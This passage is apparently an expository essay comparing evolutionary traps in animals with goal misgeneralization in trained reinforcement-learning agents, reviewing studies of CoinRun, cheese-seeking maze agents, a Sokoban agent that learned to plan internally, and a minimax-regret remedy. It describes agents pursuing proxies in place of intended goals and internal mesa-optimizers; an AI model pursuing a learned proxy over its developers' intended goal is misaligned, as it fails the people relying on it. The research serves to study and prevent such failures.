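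The objection still partly holds here. Genes guide the growth of a nervous system rather than encoding reflexes directly, so selection shapes a mayfly's behaviour less directly than gradient descent shapes a network's. Pope's point about fitness as a concept also holds, since no mayfly ever represented fitness. But this does not count against the occurrence thesis, which is about systems that have no such representation.

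Gull chicks and pigeons peck partly because of what they have learned, so Pope's objection partly applies to them. It barely applies to the mayflies and the hatchlings.

### Did evolution succeed?

Jacob Cannell's *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* accepts that evolution optimizes something like fitness but denies that humans are an example of failure. Cannell measures success by the number of copies of a species' genes, and on this measure humans score more than 10,000 times as high as a typical species of great ape. Cannell also argues that if intelligence usually led a species to stop reproducing, we should expect to find ruins of earlier civilizations that died out, and we have found none.

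Critics replied that selection favours genes that increase their share of the gene pool, whatever happens to the size of the population. One of them, who writes as TekhneMakre, imagined two genes. Gene A makes its carriers reproduce slightly more than others, but every copy of it makes the whole species reproduce slightly less. Gene B does the reverse. Gene A will spread to every member of the species, even if the species then dies out, and gene B will disappear. This kind of selection therefore does not favour a large population. Cannell answered that selection also acts between groups and between species, which can work against a gene like A, and that humans do well by any reasonable measure anyway.

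The two continued in a dialogue, *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, where much of their disagreement was about whether to judge individuals or species. Cannell holds that a population can serve the objective well even if almost none of its members do. TekhneMakre was asking what individual people try to achieve.

A female mayfly whose eggs all die on a road adds nothing to the number of copies of her genes or to their share of the population, so it doesn't matter here which of the two we count. If the counterpart of a trained network is a single animal, she has failed even if her species is thriving, just as a lander that crashes into a crater has failed even if most landers of the same design landed safely.

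Cannell also points out that in many species only a small fraction of individuals reproduce, so one animal's failure to reproduce is not unusual. TekhneMakre responded by asking whether the individual would obviously have reproduced more if it had been trying to. This is often hard to answer, but it is easy for a mayfly that lays a healthy packet of eggs on asphalt with a creek nearby. She failed because she laid her eggs in the wrong place, not because she starved or was eaten before she could lay them.

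TekhneMakre conceded that evolution has no utility function in the sense that matters for alignment, because it does not plan or prefer any long-run future. A reader of the dialogue argued more bluntly that nothing can be misaligned with natural selection because selection is just what happens. TekhneMakre therefore proposed the term *selection-misaligned* for cases in which a process selects strongly for one thing and produces a general, strategic optimizer that pursues another.

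By TekhneMakre's definition, a mayfly cannot be selection-misaligned, because she is not a strategic optimizer. But the concession that the selecting process need not want anything makes the animal comparison easier to defend. The argument then needs only a process that favours some results over others, and an animal whose behaviour used to produce those results but no longer does. TekhneMakre's definition also requires the animal to be a certain way inside, which the occurrence thesis holds is unnecessary.

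### A general theory of proxy failure

*Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) presents a single theory of *proxy failure* in evolution, brains and organizations. In this theory, a *regulator* has a *goal* and rewards or selects *agents* according to a *proxy* for that goal. *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the paper with commentaries from other researchers.

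Their opening example comes from Hanoi in 1902, where the French colonial government wanted fewer rats and eventually paid one cent for each rat's tail. Residents brought in thousands of tails. Soon people noticed live rats without tails, perhaps spared so they could breed, and some residents were farming rats for the bounty. The government was the regulator, the residents were the agents, and tails were the proxy.

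Regulators rely on proxies because they often cannot observe their goal directly, cannot foresee every consequence of what they reward, and need a single scale for ranking their options. John and colleagues argue that two conditions then create pressure for the proxy to diverge from the goal. Agents must gain or lose according to the proxy, and there must be ways to raise the proxy that do not serve the goal. Agents that find those ways do better, whether they find them on purpose or by random variation. Other pressures can counteract this one. For example, managers have a reason to correct sales targets that drift too far from profit, because the company could otherwise go bankrupt.

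John and colleagues apply this scheme to three fields:

- In neuroscience, they treat dopamine as the brain's proxy for value. Addictive drugs raise the signal directly, so the brain overvalues taking the drug.
- In economics, one company paid its typists by the keystroke, and some apparently spent their lunch hours tapping the same key.
- In ecology, an observer saw 18 newborn opossums compete for 13 teats. Speed in this race works as a proxy for health, and the newborns of such species have unusually strong forearms.

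They also extend the scheme to evolution as a whole, where natural selection is the highest regulator, all living things are its agents, and its goal is for them to pass on their genes. They mean this as *teleonomy*, the practice in biology of describing a system as if it had a purpose because the description is useful.

In a commentary, Jonathan Bartlett writes that teleonomy lets biologists discuss purposes built into a mechanism without deciding whether those purposes are "really" there. A mayfly's nervous system might qualify, since something in it links polarized light to egg-laying. Natural selection is a harder case because, although some animals leave more descendants than others, no part of the process registers how many genes an animal has passed on and responds accordingly.

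In his commentary, George Ainslie questions whether fitness is the right goal even for the brain. Natural selection is slow, so within a lifetime an animal's goals have to depend on reward, and Ainslie considers the link between reward and fitness purely historical. On this view, we could also judge a person or a rat by how much reward they get. That standard is of little help with a mayfly, whose reflex does not depend on learning from reward.

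Evolution differs from the Hanoi government in a way that neither commentary mentions. The government paid for the proxy, so a farmed rat's tail earned the same cent as any other. Natural selection only ever favoured leaving descendants, even though it produced a mayfly whose reflex follows a proxy, polarized light. When that reflex draws her to a road, she leaves no descendants there because her eggs die.

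If we instead treat the mayfly as the regulator, since she chooses among surfaces by their polarized light, the first condition fails, because a road gains nothing when a mayfly chooses it and nobody makes roads shinier to attract mayflies. The main mechanism in John and colleagues' theory therefore does not explain her mistake. Her case better fits a brief remark elsewhere in their article, that a proxy can reflect only a limited set of past environments, the ancestral one for an organism and the training one for an AI. Even random change is therefore likely to separate the proxy from the goal.

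The same difference exists in machine learning. A developer may reward the wrong thing, as the Hanoi government did, and get a system that earns the reward without doing what the developer wanted. Barnett's lander was rewarded only for landing between the flags, which was what its developers wanted, but it still learned to steer toward red ground. In this respect it resembles the mayfly rather than the rat farmers.

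## Do simple reinforcement-learning agents fail in the same way, and without search?

Barnett's lander that steers to red ground was a thought experiment. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues published the first experiments in which trained agents failed in a similar way. They used arcade-style games that generate new levels at random, so an agent can't succeed by memorizing a route. Each agent was a feedforward network that received an image of the screen and chose a move. The researchers trained it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard method that lets an agent play and then slightly raises the probability of moves that turned out better than expected. The networks did not keep learning during the tests.

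### Coins, cheese, gems and keys

In the game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. Langosco and colleagues then moved it to random places that the agent could reach. The agent still skilfully reached the right-hand end and usually went straight past the coin.

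The agent did not ignore the coin completely. The researchers worked out how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would miss it, and their agent missed it somewhat less often. The failure also became much rarer when a few training levels had the coin elsewhere.

A second agent learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When the cheese was somewhere else, the agent went to the corner anyway.

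In a third experiment, the agent earned reward for reaching a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze, so it could not rely on position. The test mazes contained a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. Excluding mazes where the red line blocked the way to the gem, the agent chose the gem 89 percent of the time (n = 102). Training had never separated the line's colour from its shape, so whether this is a failure depends on what the designers wanted. If they wanted the agent to seek lines, it made the same mistake as Barnett's lander.

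The researchers also built Barnett's game of keys and chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good way to earn reward. The test reversed this ratio. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys in its inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen. A picture of a key attracted it, much as a painted rod made a gull chick peck.

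### The wall that wasn't solid

PPO trains a policy, which chooses moves, together with a value estimate, which predicts how much reward will follow from the current situation and helps to train the policy. Langosco and colleagues checked whether the two had learned the same proxy in CoinRun.

They had not. The value estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a visible coin made no noticeable difference. The estimate peaked just before the end wall, where the coin had been in training. The researchers then made the wall permeable. The agent kept moving right and passed through the wall every time it got there (n = 114), whereas an agent steering toward its highest value estimate would have stopped at the wall or gone back to it.

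This is some evidence against search, because it rules out one obvious kind, in which the agent predicts the results of its moves and picks the move whose result has the highest value estimate. It doesn't rule out a planner inside the policy that judges moves by some other standard, and Langosco and colleagues did not look for one.

### A hundred training histories

Each of these experiments compared one or two proxies with the intended target. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) asked whether knowing how an agent was trained lets us predict what it will pursue.

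Their agents moved around small mazes to find an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Three colours and four shapes gave twelve possible goals. The researchers trained one agent on each goal with PPO, then trained copies of each agent on a second goal, for a total of 108 agents. They later trained 190 more, most of them in mazes that also contained a worthless distractor object.

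Each test maze contained two objects, and the researchers recorded which one the agent reached first, if either. They used all 276 pairs from a set of 24 objects, some with a colour or shape that had never been a goal, and ran each agent 100 times on each pair. A given goal appears in only 23 of these pairs, so most of the tests had no right answer and measured what the agent had learned to pursue rather than whether it failed.

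Nothing in training required the agents to behave consistently in such mazes. To see whether they did, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that

P(A before B) = σ(score of A − score of B)

where σ is the same S-shaped function as in the model of the pigeons. If these scores exist, an agent that prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C more strongly than either. The researchers fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. Leaving out near-ties, they predicted the preferred object correctly in 89.73 percent of cases.

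Shape generally attracted the agents more than colour did. Of all the features, crosses attracted them most and black, which was also the colour of the walls, attracted them least. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, but an agent trained on a red diamond preferred red things to diamonds.

Early goals also affected the agents' later preferences. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still preferred blue things and diamonds, although neither feature earned it any reward in the second stage. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent's preference for that feature grew stronger and it learned less about the new one. For example, an agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross had a much weaker preference for crosses than an agent trained only on the red cross.

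### A rule borrowed from animal learning

Brown and Young explain these patterns with a model they call *latent policy gradients*. It replaces the 4.8 million adjustable numbers in each network with a list of ten, *w*, and simulates how training changes them. If φ lists the features of an object, the agent's value for the object is

v = φ · Sw

and each step of training on that object changes *w* in proportion to

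(1 − τv) · σ(v)(1 − σ(v)) · Sᵀφ

The table of numbers *S* describes how easily the agent learns each feature and how much training on one feature affects another. The agent stops learning as the value of the goal approaches 1/τ, where τ is a constant, because the first bracket approaches zero.

A simple case shows how this produces the results above. Suppose all features are equally easy to learn, start at zero and do not affect one another, and learning stops when the goal is worth 1. Training on a red diamond then gives red and diamond 0.5 each. A red cross is already worth 0.5 because it is red, so training on a red cross next adds only 0.5, split equally between red and cross.

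| Training | Value of red | Value of diamond | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

After the goal changes, the diamond keeps its value, red becomes more valuable, and the cross ends up with half the value it would otherwise have had. The order of the two goals also matters. The real agents learned some features more easily than others. The fitted strengths were 8.9 for crosses, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamonds and 1.6 for black, which explains why red lost to the cross but beat the diamond.

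Brown and Young were partly inspired by the Rescorla–Wagner model, a 1972 theory of Pavlovian learning. In that model, an animal learns about a cue only to the extent that the cues present don't already predict what follows. A rat that knows a light means food will therefore learn little about a tone that starts to accompany the light. Psychologists call this *blocking*, and the agent that learned little about crosses because it already valued red shows much the same effect.

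A single model with 57 fitted parameters covers all 298 agents. Its average error was 0.151, against 0.368 for random guessing and 0.125 for the best possible model that adds up the values of features. The error rose to 0.204 when the model used only the last goal, but just to 0.153 when it left out the order of the goals, so order had only a small effect overall. The model also worked reasonably well on agents with two stages of training when it was fitted only to agents with one.

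Brown and Young tested one kind of network in one kind of maze, and trained each agent only once. A more serious limitation for the occurrence thesis is that their model describes how preferences form, and an agent could act on those preferences either by reflex or by planning. Consistent preferences don't show which it is doing, because a planner would have them, and so would an agent that is simply drawn to each object by the sum of its features.

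### Looking inside a maze-solving agent

To find out whether an agent searches, researchers have to look inside it or find behaviour that only one kind of process would produce. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues tried both on one of Langosco and colleagues' cheese-seeking agents. In its training mazes, the cheese could be anywhere in a five-by-five block at the top right.

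This agent did not always head for the corner. The researchers ran it in about 5,200 mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the corner forked, and it reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of them. They predicted whether it would reach the cheese with 82.4 percent accuracy, using the cheese's distance from the corner and two measures of its distance from the fork.

The number of steps along the path and the straight-line distance have different implications for search. These mazes have no loops, so only one route leads from the fork to the cheese, and only its length should affect the choice of an agent that seeks reward soon. Mini and colleagues found that the straight-line distance also helped predict the choice, and concluded that seeing cheese nearby activates its pursuit. Nearby food had a similar effect on Köhler's dogs.

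However, the evidence for this visual pull is weak. Leaving out the straight-line distance lowered the accuracy only from 82.4 to 81.7 percent, and the researchers are more cautious about the pull in an appendix than in the main text. They also examined 13 agents trained with different cheese regions. A longer path to the cheese made all 13 less likely to pursue it, but a longer straight-line distance did so for only nine.

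The researchers are confident that path length affects the agent's behavior. In one pair of mazes with the same straight-line distances, the agent was far less likely to go for the cheese when the path to it was longer. Simple attraction to visible cheese can't explain this. Some part of the network must respond to the route, but the network need not generate several routes and choose among them.

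Mini and colleagues found that 11 of the 128 channels at one stage of the network mark where the cheese is. Each channel is a grid of numbers that corresponds roughly to the layout of the maze. They could often send the agent to a chosen place by changing just one of the 32,768 numbers at that stage. When they replaced the 11 channels with those from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere, the agent's favoured move at the fork changed in 40 percent of cases, compared with 11 percent when the other maze had the cheese in the same place.

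The agent therefore tracks the cheese's position and uses it, as Barnett's lander does with the red ground. A reflex can also use a target's position, and nobody has shown whether this network plans its route.

### An agent that learned to plan

The training method doesn't settle whether an agent searches. PPO is *model-free*, meaning that it does not give the agent a built-in model for predicting what its actions will do. But *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) found that an agent trained without such a model can still learn to plan.

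They studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle impossible. The agent's network has a memory and runs through its layers three times before each move. Its designers gave it no model of the game and no search procedure. (They used another model-free training method instead of PPO.)

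Bush and colleagues counted the agent as planning only if it met three conditions:

1. It forms plans, meaning sequences of possible future actions.
2. It evaluates them by predicting their consequences.
3. The plans influence what it does.

For the first condition, they used *linear probes*, very simple classifiers that predict a specific piece of information from a network's internal activity. For each square of the board, one probe predicted whether the agent would later step onto the square, and from which direction. Another predicted whether the agent would push a box off the square, and which way. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the second probe scored between 0.91 and 0.93 for each direction using the network's middle layer. A probe given only what was on the square scored between 0 and 0.31. The network therefore contained information about future pushes that the probe had not simply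 worked out from the square.

When the researchers drew the decoded moves on the board, they saw connected routes growing forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In some examples the agent started with an obvious route, dropped it when it turned out to be blocked, and built another. These examples are the main evidence for the second condition, but they are less conclusive than the rest because they rely on the researchers' interpretation of the pictures. But the agent's plans also improved with more time, as the decoded plan predicted its later behaviour increasingly well when the researchers made it stand still for five moves.

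The researchers tested the third condition by changing the agent's plans. In 200 levels built for the test, the agent could take a short or a long path to the boxes, and it normally took the short one. The researchers altered its internal activity so that it represented the short path as squares it would never visit, and the start of the long path as its next step. The agent then took the long path in 90 to 99 percent of cases, depending on the layer altered, compared with 28 to 34 percent after random changes of similar size. Attempts to make it push a box along a longer route succeeded in 56 to 81 percent of cases, compared with 4 to 32 percent after random changes.

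Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced how a network of the same design builds its plans. Each of several channels stands for movement in one direction, and high activity at a square means that a box there will go that way. The process runs roughly as follows:

1. The network activates a few squares next to the boxes and targets.
2. Learned connections extend these into routes, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets.
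3. A wall or other obstacle produces negative activity, which spreads back along the route and erases it.
4. If two routes for the same box remain, the more active one suppresses the other.

The researchers repeatedly erased what the 59 route-carrying channels had stored from earlier moves, and the share of puzzles the agent solved fell by 57.6 percent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by only 10.5 percent. The researchers also found the main parts of this process in four more networks they trained separately.

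This is internal search in the sense used here, because the network generates routes, favours some over others and picks one. Taufeeque and colleagues call it a mesa-optimizer. One could object that its objective is not very explicit. Each move slightly reduced the agent's reward in training, but the activity that decides between routes does not record their length. The agent usually takes the shorter route because it connects to the target first, and the researchers used this to make the agent take a longer one. Its standard for choosing routes therefore differs from the training objective, though the difference is harmless.

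Bush and colleagues also examined a feedforward network of 24 blocks that played Sokoban. It had no memory in which to develop a plan from one moment to the next, but they found preliminary signs that it refined a plan from one block to the next. Langosco and colleagues' agents were all feedforward, but that alone doesn't show that they did not plan.

### Which agent probably doesn't search?

Of the agents in these games, the CoinRun agent is the most plausible example of failure without search. A player who doesn't look ahead does badly at Sokoban, but could get a long way in CoinRun by running right and jumping over obstacles. The CoinRun agent also ran through the wall regardless of its own value estimate. The cheese-seeking agent is a worse example because an unfamiliar maze is harder to navigate by reflex and because the agent responds to path length.

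An agent that looks up its moves in a table doesn't search, and it could pass Langosco and colleagues' test for goal misgeneralization by heading for the place where the reward used to be. But it would probably fail Shah and colleagues' requirement that the system still be capable of the intended task, because the table has no entry for where the reward is, and teaching the agent a new destination could take about as long as training it from scratch. A convincing example needs an agent whose skills carry over to new levels, as the CoinRun agent's do, and evidence that it doesn't plan.

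### Animals and agents compared

| System | Misleading cue | Intended target | Skill that remains | Later feedback | Evidence against search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* | Molecules that bind to a receptor | Nutrients | Swimming toward higher concentrations | No energy from the sugar | Very strong: the pathway is known |
| Mayfly | Polarized light from asphalt | Water | Flying, finding a surface and laying | Touches the dry road but lays anyway | Moderate to strong |
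| Turtle hatchling | Bright, low horizon inland | Sea | Crawling in a steady direction | None before its only crawl | Moderate to strong: circles with one eye covered |
| Pigeon in omission training | Lit key | Grain | Pecking the key | Loses grain whenever it pecks | Strong for the peck: pecks when this costs food, but not when it would prevent a shock |
| CoinRun agent | Right-hand end of the level | Coin | Avoiding enemies and obstacles | None | Indirect: ignores its own value estimate |
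| Cheese-seeking agent | Upper right corner | Cheese | Finding its way through new mazes | None | Weak: possible visual pull, but path length matters |
| Gem-seeking agent | Yellow | Yellow diagonal line | Finding its way through new mazes | None | Untested |
| Key-collecting agent | Keys | Open chests | Collecting keys and opening chests | None | Weak: chases pictures of keys |
| Brown and Young's agents | Colour or shape shared with a goal | The goal object | Reaching objects in new mazes | None in tests, though early preferences survive further training | Untested |

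The agents have an explicit training objective and a known training history. Unlike biologists, who can't rerun the mayfly's evolution with a different cue, researchers can change one part of an agent's training history and train again. Brown and Young did this more than a hundred times.

The animals are much better evidence than the agents that no search takes place. Some of them also keep following the cue after it has harmed them, whereas the agents in these tests had no chance to learn from their mistakes. The mayflies and turtles fail, with real losses, in places that nobody designed as a test, while Langosco and colleagues chose their test levels to separate the proxy from the reward.

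The two kinds of evidence support each other, but together they don't establish that a trained agent can follow a proxy without planning. The mayfly shows that an evolved system can do this, while the CoinRun agent shows only that a trained system can follow a proxy. The CoinRun agent might still plan, especially since training has produced planning in a Sokoban agent that had no built-in planner.

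Researchers could look for plans in the CoinRun agent with the methods that worked in Sokoban, but a negative result would be hard to interpret. Bush and colleagues also tried to find the Sokoban agent's plan as a list of moves, using probes to predict, for example, what it would do in three steps' time. Those probes did only a little better than probes given only the board. The agent stored its plan square by square, so a researcher who had tried only the move probes might have concluded that it had no plan.

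## What decides whether such a failure occurs?

Machine-learning researchers and ecologists have modeled how such failures arise, largely independently of each other, and neither group lists search among the conditions. If pursuing the wrong goal required search, models that leave search out should not produce the failure.

Langosco and colleagues suggest two necessary conditions. Training must be varied enough for the agent to learn skills that carry over to new situations, and there must be a proxy that later stops matching the reward. Most realistic tasks meet both conditions, so the two together can't be enough. Langosco and colleagues think the outcome depends mostly on whether the network and its learning algorithm favour the proxy, perhaps because it is simpler than the intended goal or gives the agent more frequent feedback.

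### When the proxy is good enough for training

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* makes the second condition precise. Distinguishing situations make up a share α of the situations in training and a share β of those after training. Scores run from 0 to 1. Training is never perfect, so we assume that it may stop at any policy whose average score is within ε of the best possible.

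The theorem states that if α ≤ ε, at least one policy that training may stop at pursues the proxy perfectly in every situation. The proof is short:

1. Outside distinguishing situations, pursuing the proxy is also the best way to pursue the training objective, so the policy loses nothing.
2. In a distinguishing situation, it can lose at most 1, the whole score.
3. Its average loss in training is therefore at most α, which is within the tolerance ε.
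4. If each distinguishing situation costs it more than C, its average loss after training is more than βC.

Suppose a mouse in a maze earns 1 for reaching cheese, which is in the top left corner in 99 percent of training mazes. A mouse that always runs to that corner earns nothing in the other 1 percent, so its average loss is 0.01 × 1 = 0.01. If ε is 0.02, this policy counts as near-optimal. If the cheese is elsewhere in 90 percent of later mazes, the same policy loses an average of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 out of a possible 1.

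The proof depends on how often the proxy misleads multiplied by the loss from each mistake. If the loss from each mistake were only 0.1, the proxy could mislead the mouse in 20 percent of training mazes and the average loss would still be 0.02. If α is zero, as it was for Barnett's imaginary lander, ε can be zero too, so a perfectly optimized system could still follow the proxy.

A policy in this theorem is any rule that gives each action a probability in each situation, so both a lookup table and a planner qualify. The theorem therefore applies to systems without search, but it shows only that training *may* stop at a proxy-seeking policy. The researchers state that they describe when goal misgeneralization is possible and do not model which policies a network tends to learn.

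### How rare is too rare?

The researchers also trained agents on mixtures of ordinary and distinguishing mazes to see how large α had to be in practice. In the first game the cheese was usually in the corner, and in the second it was usually on a dish. The third was a version of Barnett's game, with 3 keys and 10 chests in ordinary mazes and 10 keys and 3 chests in distinguishing ones.

With standard training, the agents in the corner game and the key game pursued the proxy unless at least about 10 percent of the training mazes were distinguishing. In the dish game, about 1 percent was enough to prevent the failure, and training for much longer lowered that threshold slightly.

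The share of training situations that must distinguish the goal from its proxy varies by task. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues' agents generalized much better when the coin was placed randomly in just 2 percent of training levels, and more random placement helped further. In the maze task, the cheese was placed anywhere within a region at the top right, and the agents kept using location as a proxy until that region was quite large.

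Developers can look for these situations instead of waiting for them to turn up. An agent's *regret* in a situation is the difference between the best possible score there and the score it gets. In *minimax regret* training, an adversary chooses the situations in which the agent's regret is highest, and the agent learns to minimize that regret. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret wherever the cheese is away from the corner, so the adversary keeps choosing such mazes until the agent can no longer score well by ignoring the cheese. The researchers proved that any policy whose highest regret is within ε of the lowest achievable also scores within ε of the best after training, whatever the value of β. This guarantee covers only situations that the adversary could have chosen.

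Real adversaries are imperfect. One method the researchers tested saves high-regret mazes and replays them, and another also edits them. In the corner game, every regret-based method prevented the failure when 1 percent of the mazes were distinguishing, while standard training needed 10 percent. The strongest combination, which edited mazes and used the exact best score for each, was robust in all three games at every nonzero share of distinguishing mazes tested, down to one in 100,000.

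The editing method did worse than standard training in the key game when it had to estimate the best score from past attempts. An agent rarely gets a high score by luck in a maze with few chests, so the method underestimated how far the agent fell short of the best score. Replay can't help if no distinguishing maze ever appears, but editing can if it creates one. All these methods also need a reward that is correct in the rare situations.

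The remedy changes which mazes the agent trains on but not the design of its network. This is good evidence that the mix of training situations affects whether the failure occurs. Search may also make a difference, since the researchers did not examine whether their agents planned.

### Why training might settle on the proxy

When both the proxy and the intended goal score well enough, something else has to decide between them. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, propose that simplicity does. They studied an idealized Bayesian learner, which spreads its belief over possible policies and updates it after each attempt at the task. After *n* attempts, this learner favours a simpler policy over a better one if

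λ₂ − λ₁ > (n / log n) · (G₁ − G₂)

where G₁ and G₂ are the average regrets of the simpler and the better policy. Their complexities, λ₁ and λ₂, measure roughly how finely the network's internal numbers must be set to produce each policy.

Suppose the two policies differ in complexity by 200, and the simpler one scores zero in the situations that distinguish them but is otherwise perfect. If those situations make up 20 percent of training, the difference in regret is 0.2 and the learner switches to the better policy after about 9,100 attempts. If they make up 2 percent, it switches after about 117,000. These figures are only illustrative because the formula leaves out smaller terms. On this account, the proxy survives longer when exceptions are rare, and a learner whose training ends before the switch will still have the proxy.

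Elliott and colleagues tested the idea on an open 11-by-11 grid. In one typical run, 60 percent of the episodes had randomly placed cheese and the rest had it in the top left corner. The agent first moved up or left with equal probability. It then headed for the corner, going through the cheese if that was on the way, and finally learned to go straight to the cheese. Over 25 such runs, the estimated complexity averaged 28 in the first stage, 126 in the second and 329 in the third. If the researchers had stopped training during the second stage, their agent would have sought the corner.

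The proof covers the idealized learner but not gradient descent, so the experiments support the theory only in broad terms. Neither the formula nor the complexity measure refers to search.

### Rules that used to work on average

Ecologists start from *cue-response rules*, which link something an animal senses to something it does. An animal that meets a new object generally responds with a rule that worked for its ancestors, although *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* discusses how some animals later learn better. Cockroaches, for example, detect a striking toad by the gust its head makes (*Error management, reliability and cognitive evolution*). A single cue like this works well where it reliably indicates what the animal needs to detect.

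Robertson, Rehage and Sih (2013), in *Ecological novelty and the emergence of evolutionary traps*, developed a theory of when animals fall for such traps. According to Zimmer (2013), in *Freeing Animals From Our Evolutionary Traps*, they predict that a trap is more likely to work if it closely resembles a cue that was reliable in the past, especially one that was dangerous to ignore. Zimmer describes a Cuban tree frog in Florida that swallowed a Christmas light. For thousands of years, the only thing glowing on a tree had been an insect, so a frog that attacked small glows got a meal.

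The harm that each kind of mistake can do also matters. Johnson et al. (2013) point out that people sometimes take sticks for snakes but rarely take snakes for sticks. The first mistake is harmless and the second can be deadly, so a rule that errs toward seeing snakes does better than an unbiased one.

*Signal detection theory* shows how far such a rule should lean. In the version used by Trimmer, Ehlman and Sih (2017), in *Predicting behavioural responses to novel organisms*, an animal receives a signal of strength *x* and flees if it is above a threshold. The best threshold is the value of *x* at which

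P(x | danger) / P(x | safe) = [(1 − p) / p] · (cost of needless flight / cost of failing to flee)

where *p* is the probability of danger. In their main example, *p* is 0.1, and signals vary around 0 when the animal is safe and around 2 when it is in danger, with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose that failing to flee costs 20 times as much as fleeing needlessly. The right-hand side is then 9/20, or 0.45, and the best threshold is 0.6. An animal using it flees from 92 percent of dangers and also on 27 percent of safe occasions. If a harmless newcomer looks exactly like a predator, the animal will flee from 92 percent of newcomers too. The rule was the best available before they arrived, and it works by comparing one number with another.

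Trimmer and colleagues' full model also lets the threshold depend on how much energy the animal has stored. When harmless lookalikes appeared on 22.5 percent of occasions, expected reproductive success fell by about 75 percent. The lookalikes never attacked, but animals that kept hiding ran low on energy and then had to feed even when real predators might be near. Adjusting the thresholds to the new conditions still left a loss of more than 60 percent, because the animals could not tell lookalikes from predators. Prey that had made few mistakes before the lookalikes appeared could suffer more than prey that had made many.

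The same reasoning applies to a mayfly, although she faces the reverse problem of whether to accept a surface. An adult female that rejects real water may die before she finds more, so a rule that accepts doubtful surfaces could have been a good one. *Enhancing the ecological realism of evolutionary mismatch theory* (2022) extends the approach to animals that can approach, avoid or ignore something. But the approach's simple predictions do not always hold. In *The erroneous signals of detection theory*, Trimmer, Ehlman and colleagues showed that in many biological situations, more predators can make prey less responsive to an ambiguous cue.

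### Cues that tell the wrong time

An animal can also do the right thing at the wrong time. Many migrating birds use day length to decide when to leave for their breeding grounds, but the best time to arrive depends on conditions there that they cannot yet observe. *Cues and the optimal timing of activities under environmental changes* (McNamara, Barta and colleagues, 2011) models such an animal as choosing its date by a linear function of a cue's value. If the best date is T* and the animal acts at T, it loses K(T − T*)² in fitness, where a larger K means a greater loss for the same timing error.

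Even the best line makes mistakes. If ρ is the correlation between the cue and the best date, and σ is the standard deviation of the best date from year to year, the average loss is

Kσ²(1 − ρ²)

Now suppose that the climate changes. The average best date shifts by *a* standard deviations and the average cue by *b* of its own, while the correlation stays the same. An animal that keeps using its old line suffers an additional loss of

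Kσ²(a − ρb)²

Day length doesn't change with the climate, so *b* is zero for a bird that relies on it. If the best date moves by one standard deviation, the bird loses an extra Kσ². If the bird instead relies on a temperature cue that has a correlation of 0.75 with the best date, and the cue also moves by one standard deviation, the extra loss is only a sixteenth as large.

A cue that was more closely correlated with the best date can also cause a larger loss when conditions change. If the cue shifts by two standard deviations and the best date by only half of one, an animal whose cue had a correlation of 0.25 with the best date has no extra loss. If the correlation had been 1, the extra loss would be 2.25Kσ², because the animal would follow the cue too far.

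McNamara and colleagues distinguish two causes of harm. The cue may have become less informative, or it may be as informative as before but the animal's old response to it no longer suits the environment. The second cause is closer to goal misgeneralization, since the animal still responds reliably to its cue. The model produces both kinds of harm with only a linear response to the cue and a change in the environment.

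### Spider mites that kept choosing cucumber

Models can show that a trap would follow from certain assumptions, but biologists rarely see one form. *Trapped by habitat choice* (Mortier and Bonte, 2020) describes a trap that formed by accident during an attempt to breed two-spotted spider mites with different food preferences.

They put 100 female mites from each of twelve populations on a strip of film between a tomato leaf and a cucumber leaf. Four populations had to choose tomato, four cucumber, and four each in alternate rounds. After a day, they kept only the mites that had made the required choice and let them breed on tomato. They repeated this for ten generations.

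The selection had no clear effect on the mites' preference. All three groups continued to favour cucumber, including the populations in which only mites found on tomato had been allowed to breed. At the start, females produced about as many offspring on cucumber as on tomato, but by the end they produced fewer on cucumber. Mortier and Bonte think chance genetic changes had reduced the mites' performance on cucumber, while living on tomato maintained their performance there. The plants had stayed the same, so the preference became a trap because the mites had changed.

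Even strong selection can't remove a preference that all the animals share. Mortier and Bonte think a lack of inherited variation is the most likely reason the mites' preference stayed the same, though they did not measure how mites inherit it. Experience also had some effect, since mites raised on tomato chose tomato more often than mites raised on cucumber did.

The mites wandered between the leaves for the first few hours, so they may have been sampling both. Mortier and Bonte doubt that the mites were judging how well they would do on each plant, because the mites' preference did not shift as cucumber became worse for them.

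### How well do the two kinds of model match?

One can read the theorem about α and ε as a description of natural selection.

| In the theorem | In natural selection |
|---|---|
| α, the share of training situations in which the proxy misleads | The share of ancestral occasions on which the cue misled |
| The score lost in each such situation | The fitness lost through each mistake |
| ε, the shortfall that training tolerates | The smallest fitness difference that selection can act on |
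| β, the share of such situations after training | The share of occasions on which the cue misleads after the environment changes |

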